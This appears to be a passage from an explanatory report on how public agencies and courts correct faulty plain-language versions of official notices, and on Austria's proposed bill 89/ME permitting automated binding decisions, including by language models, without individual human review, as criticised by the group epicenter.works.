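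Suppose the agency finds that it sent 400 households a plain version of the invented notice that gave 2 June as the last day to ask for a hearing, when the right date was 31 May. It should first stop sending that version, then contact the households whose deadline is closest, by telephone or text message as well as by post. A correction should open with the mistake and the right information: "We told you that you could ask for a hearing until 2 June. The last day is 31 May." A complete new letter with only the date changed is a poor correction because few people would compare it with the old one.

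Households that have already lost something need more than an apology. Staff should look for requests that arrived on 1 or 2 June and treat them as on time if the law allows it. If the version left out the option to keep the old benefit during an appeal, the agency should offer that benefit again from the date of the cut. People who never appealed because the version gave a false reason are harder to find, since they won't be in any list of late requests. The agency has to write to all of them, explain the real reason and, where it can, give them a fresh period to respond. In some places it may need to issue a new official notice to restart the time limit, as in the Bavarian ruling on corrected judgments.

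A court that corrects a faulty version it has published online should note the correction and its date on the page, because the parties may still have the first version on paper.

### Austria's plan to remove the reviewer

Austria is considering a bill, 89/ME, that would let authorities issue some binding decisions without a human reviewing the individual result. It would add a section 18a to the General Administrative Procedure Act, which sets the default rules for matters from social assistance to building permits. This account comes from epicenter.works, a digital rights group campaigning against the bill. In September 2026, the group expected parliament to debate it that autumn and winter.

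Under the bill, later regulations would largely determine which kinds of cases authorities can automate. The bill itself does not exclude asylum or social assistance. Depending on the subject, a federal minister, a state government or one of about 2,092 municipalities could make the choice. The bill includes four safeguards: traceability, a testing phase, the ability to intervene, and ongoing checks. Austrian courts have long required a human official to keep "decisive influence" over an automated decision, and epicenter.works argues that the four safeguards do not test for this.

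Automation can be reasonable when a program applies a fixed income limit, because it gives the same result every time and staff can test it thoroughly before using it. The group mainly objects that the bill treats language models like such programs. The group thinks a model's errors are harder to foresee and its reasoning cannot be fully explained. Even if a testing phase found no errors, untested cases could still contain them, as with any sample.

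Most of the checks on a plain-language version would also fail for fully automated decisions, because a reason the model invented would already be in the official text. Under the bill, the recipient would often be the first person to compare the decision with the facts, and would have two weeks to challenge it. The authority could revoke the decision on its own initiative for up to two months, in some cases by citing a "systemic" error without identifying a specific one.
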